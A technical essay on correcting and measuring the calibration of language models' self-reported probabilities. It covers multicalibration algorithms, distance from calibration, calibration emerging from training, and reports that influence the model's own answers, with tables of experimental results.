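Finally, the prediction must not influence the outcome. This holds if the model gives its report and its answer in separate conversations and nobody trains the model on the result.

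### Correcting logged reports from outside

A developer can log a model's self-reports, sample its answers to the same questions and run the algorithm on the log to get a list of shifts. As *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains, the developer has to keep that list and apply the shifts one at a time to each new prediction. In the example, software would lower a new medical report of 70% to 60% and then to 55%.

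All the premises can hold in this arrangement, because the correction does not change the model. The guarantee then applies to the corrected number, 55%. The model still writes "70%", and users see that figure unless the interface replaces it.

The corrected reports are also not evidence that the model has information about its own accuracy. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts by predicting 0.5 for every case and adjusts the predictions until they are multicalibrated, so a developer could produce multicalibrated forecasts of whether a model's answers are correct without asking the model for a report. Self-reports add value only if they help distinguish right answers from wrong ones among questions in the same groups. A developer can check this by comparing the corrected reports with forecasts built from the constant 0.5.

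### Teaching the model the corrected numbers

The developer could fine-tune the model to state the corrected numbers itself. But the algorithm's proof covers only the answers in the log, and fine-tuning can change the model's answers, as it did when Llama's acquiescence gap moved by about 27 points. If the model learns to report exactly 55% on purely medical questions but now answers yes to 65% of them, its reports are again 10 points off, this time too low instead of too high.

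If the model reproduces the corrected numbers exactly, a group's calibration error, averaged over its cells, can rise by no more than the average change in the answer probabilities within that group. This limit is more reassuring for large groups than for small ones, because an average change of 2 points over all questions could come entirely from a group that makes up a tenth of them, where the average change would be 20 points.

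The developer can sample new answers from the trained model and test every group again. If the reports pass, the new test supports them, and the original proof adds no further support. Alternatively, the developer can keep the answers fixed by using an adapter that is active only during reports. The model would then only have to copy the corrected numbers, but the copies would be approximate, and small errors can greatly affect calibration.

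### From calibrated answers to calibrated reports

Whether a self-report is exact or approximate matters most when people use it to judge what is true. Suppose a model's answer frequencies are multicalibrated to the truth. Among medical questions to which it answers yes 70% of the time, for example, "yes" is correct for 70%, and this match holds for every other frequency and group. If the model reports those frequencies exactly, each number is both an accurate forecast of how often it will say yes and a multicalibrated confidence that "yes" is correct.

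A self-report that is slightly wrong may lose this property. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-case example that is easy to adapt to self-reports. Suppose a model answers "true" half the time to each of two statements, one false and one true. Its frequencies are perfectly calibrated, because both are 50% and one of the two statements is true. The table shows what happens when its self-reports are one percentage point off.

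| Report for the false statement | Report for the true statement | Ordinary calibration error | Distance from calibration | Mean squared error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | half |
| 49% | 51% | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.24 | none |
| 51% | 49% | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.26 | all |

Suppose a model gets one of two answers right and reports a 50% probability for each, so its calibration error is 0. If it instead reports 49% and 51%, ordinary calibration error without bins compares each report with a single outcome and jumps to about a half. *Distance from calibration* is the smallest average change that would make the reports perfectly calibrated. Here it is one percentage point, since both reports need to move by that much to return to 50%.

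Because a distance of this kind satisfies the triangle inequality, the self-report's distance from calibration is at most the answer frequencies' distance from calibration plus the self-report's average error. The same holds inside each group if the self-report is accurate on average within that group. Under this measure, approximately accurate self-reports do inherit multicalibration, and the mean squared error also changes little.

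Ordinary calibration error still matters because a small distance from calibration does little to protect people who act on a sharp threshold. The last column shows the decisions of someone who accepts a statement when the report is above 50% and rejects it when the report is below. With reports of 51% and 49%, this person gets both statements wrong, although the reports are only one point from perfect calibration.

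### When small errors are harmless

The jump occurs only if the self-report's errors are related to whether the answers are correct. Suppose that, given the answer frequency, a report's error is independent of whether the answer is correct. Then the fraction of correct answers among those with a report of v equals their average answer frequency. The ordinary calibration error is therefore no larger than the average error of the self-report, both overall and within each group.

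Rounding meets this condition, because the rounded number depends only on the original one. If an exact report would be multicalibrated, rounding it to the nearest 10% adds at most 5 percentage points of error. Rounding can also fix the problem in the example, since 49% and 51% both become 50%. The correction algorithm's final step replaces the predictions in each interval of width λ with their average, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this raises the tolerance from α to at most α + λ.

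A model would not meet the condition if it confused how often it will answer "true" with how likely the statement is to be true. Its self-report of the first may partly reflect the second, in which case the report's errors carry information about whether the statement is true. This could make the report better as a correctness confidence, as in the middle row of the table, while greatly increasing its ordinary calibration error.

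### Measuring distance from calibration

*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. It also proves that the number of samples needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for free-text questions.

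Błasiok and colleagues offer approximations that need only the reports and outcomes. One is *smooth calibration error*, the largest value of

E[w(p)·(y − p)],

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and w is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes by no more than its input does. Reports of 49% and 51% must receive nearly the same weight, so their errors almost cancel and the result is about 0.005. They prove that the true distance can be no smaller than half the smooth error and no larger than a constant times its square root. No measure that ignores the questions themselves can give a substantially tighter range.

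They also suggest fixing ordinary bins by adding the bin width to the measured error, which gives a valid upper limit on the true distance from calibration. With five equal bins, reports of 49% and 51% fall into the same bin and the measured error is 0, so the limit is 0.20. With ten, the reports fall on either side of a boundary and the measured error is 0.49, so the limit is 0.59. The true distance is 0.01. Narrow bins that happen to keep the two reports together lower the limit to about 0.02.

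### Calibration as a by-product of training

These arguments about truth assume that the model's answer frequencies are multicalibrated. Ordinary training should, in theory, produce something close to this. If predictions of 70% are 10 points too high on medical questions, lowering them would reduce the training loss. A model that has learned every simple correction of this kind has no large calibration errors left on groups it can easily recognise.

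*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea. Correcting a predictor lowers its squared loss but makes it more complex, and the paper examines whether a large enough network can learn the corrections during training. According to Nakkiran and colleagues' summary, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then after minimising the loss over slightly larger networks, none of those corrections would lower it appreciably further. Hansen and colleagues caution that proofs of this kind rely on an idealised form of training.

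Nakkiran and colleagues apply the idea to the meaning of a language model's answers. They prove that the frequency of the model's most common answer is perfectly confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain family would lower the loss. A typical adjustment lowers the probability of every wording of the most common answer whenever that answer's frequency is 70%.

A language model writes one token at a time, so to make this adjustment it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. To do that, it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up giving that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can easily predict its own answer distribution before it starts to write. They proved only part of this argument. They assume that ordinary training leaves no easy improvements, which is plausible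 but unproven.

They tested the prediction with five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of reply on grade-school mathematics. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained a small adapter to output the final answer immediately, giving each answer as often as the original model did. Where the adapter matched these frequencies closely, the original model was well calibrated. Nearly all the poor matches came from prompts that asked for written reasoning, so the test cannot fully separate difficulty in self-prediction from other effects of reasoning. The exception was the smallest model answering in full sentences without reasoning, which was hard to predict and badly calibrated, as the theory implies.

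The adapter gave one answer per run, like the models of Binder and colleagues, and never stated a percentage. Nakkiran and colleagues did not study stated probabilities. Their result links a model's calibration to how easily it can learn to predict itself, but does not show that it can describe its answer distribution when asked.

Under the theory, a model should also be calibrated on each of several sets of questions if it can predict its own answers and tell which set a question comes from. This is a form of multicalibration limited to groups the model can recognise and to the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect canonical calibration to emerge in the same way, because it would involve too many possible adjustments for a model to learn from its training data.

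### Instruction tuning and written reasoning

The theory applies only to training with a proper loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training that rewards preferred or correct answers. This fits the earlier comparison of models descended from Mistral-7B, where preference training damaged calibration much more than training on example responses, which uses a proper loss.

Base models that were underconfident on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer immediately. Instruction-tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. A model that cannot predict its final answer before working through the steps cannot make the early adjustments needed for calibration. Among base models answering without reasoning, larger or more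 accurate ones were no better calibrated.

These results limit the calibration that a self-report can inherit from a model's frequencies. The base models' frequencies were well calibrated, but a base model is poorly suited to following an instruction to state its own probabilities. The tuned models that can follow such an instruction often have frequencies that no longer match the truth, so a self-report that accurately states those frequencies can still be overconfident about the truth. A model tuned only on example responses would be the best candidate for both following the instruction and having well-calibrated frequencies.

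### When correction has helped

In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues tested ways to correct language models' confidence in answers. Each confidence score was the probability a model gave to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether an answer was correct. They grouped prompts either by clustering similar ones or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it concerned mathematics. The table gives the average squared gap between score and accuracy for some topics in the MMLU exam questions, averaged over several models.

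| Topic | Uncorrected | Basic algorithm | Improved algorithm | One correction for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Law | 0.126 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

The basic algorithm overfitted because it estimated gaps in cells with very few questions. Its mean squared error was higher than that of simple binning on all six question sets. The improved version uses larger cells, such as all scores in a group up to a given value, and ends when the error on separate validation data stops falling.

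However, a single two-parameter curve for all questions, shown in the last column, achieves most of the improvement without using the groups. Its errors are only slightly larger than those of the improved algorithm. The original scores were badly wrong in much the same way on many topics, so one correction fixed most of them.

Scores can also be uninformative even when the results look good. On the MathQA problems, the improved algorithm reached a mean squared error of 0.173 and correctly classified 77.8% of answers as right or wrong. Stating 22.2% confidence in every answer and classifying them all as wrong would give the same figures. Three of the other methods had almost identical results, so the corrected scores probably did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

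Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, mostly on tables of data about people, but also on images and text. They compared results by the calibration error of the worst group among 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. On tables, multicalibration did not significantly improve simple neural networks. It helped methods that were initially badly calibrated, but isotonic regression, which fits one rising curve from old probabilities to new ones without using groups, often did nearly as well.

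| Data and model | Uncorrected | Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Medical survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On images and text, the algorithm improved calibration for the worst group in five of six experiments, sometimes by more than half. Isotonic regression still beat it on the online comments. The algorithms also needed a wide search over settings, and they required holding back data from training, which could lower accuracy. On one set of mortgage data, the split that gave the best worst-group calibration lowered accuracy by about 2 points. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that the repeated rounding of predictions remains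 an obstacle to practical algorithms.

None of these experiments corrected self-reports, which may benefit more from correction by group. A single curve cannot help when the same stated probability corresponds to different actual rates in different groups. In the medical and coding example, isotonic regression would leave every report at 70%. Real self-reports can be that uniform, as Llama's predictions about giving in to pushback were. A developer should try a single correction first, then check calibration within each group on new data and use multicalibration if large gaps remain.

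### Reports that influence the answer

Correction becomes harder when the model's report stays in the conversation and affects its answer. Suppose a model would answer yes to a question 55% of the time, but seeing its own report moves that probability halfway towards the reported number. After a report of 70%, it answers yes 62.5% of the time. If a developer corrects the report to 62.5%, the model sees the new number and answers yes only 58.75% of the time, so the corrected report is still too high. Repeating the correction converges to 55% here, but only because the report's influence on the answer is weak enough.

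*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) studies a restricted form of this problem, in which a decision about an individual can change that individual's outcome but not the population of individuals. It assumes that a fixed function gives the probability of the outcome for each individual and decision. For a self-report, the individual would be the question and the decision would be the report.

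With the model's weights fixed, that assumption is reasonable. A developer could insert different reports into the conversation, sample the answers and estimate the probability of each answer for every combination of question and report. The multicalibration groups would then have to depend on both the question and the report. The corrected estimates would show which reports come true once the model has seen them. But a report that comes true in this way may still be wrong about the object question on its own.

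The assumption fails if the developer trains the model on the reports, because training changes the function. It also doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the reports. If users learn that a model's answers to coding questions vary widely and take those questions elsewhere, the mix of questions changes, and the developer needs new data to retest the groups.
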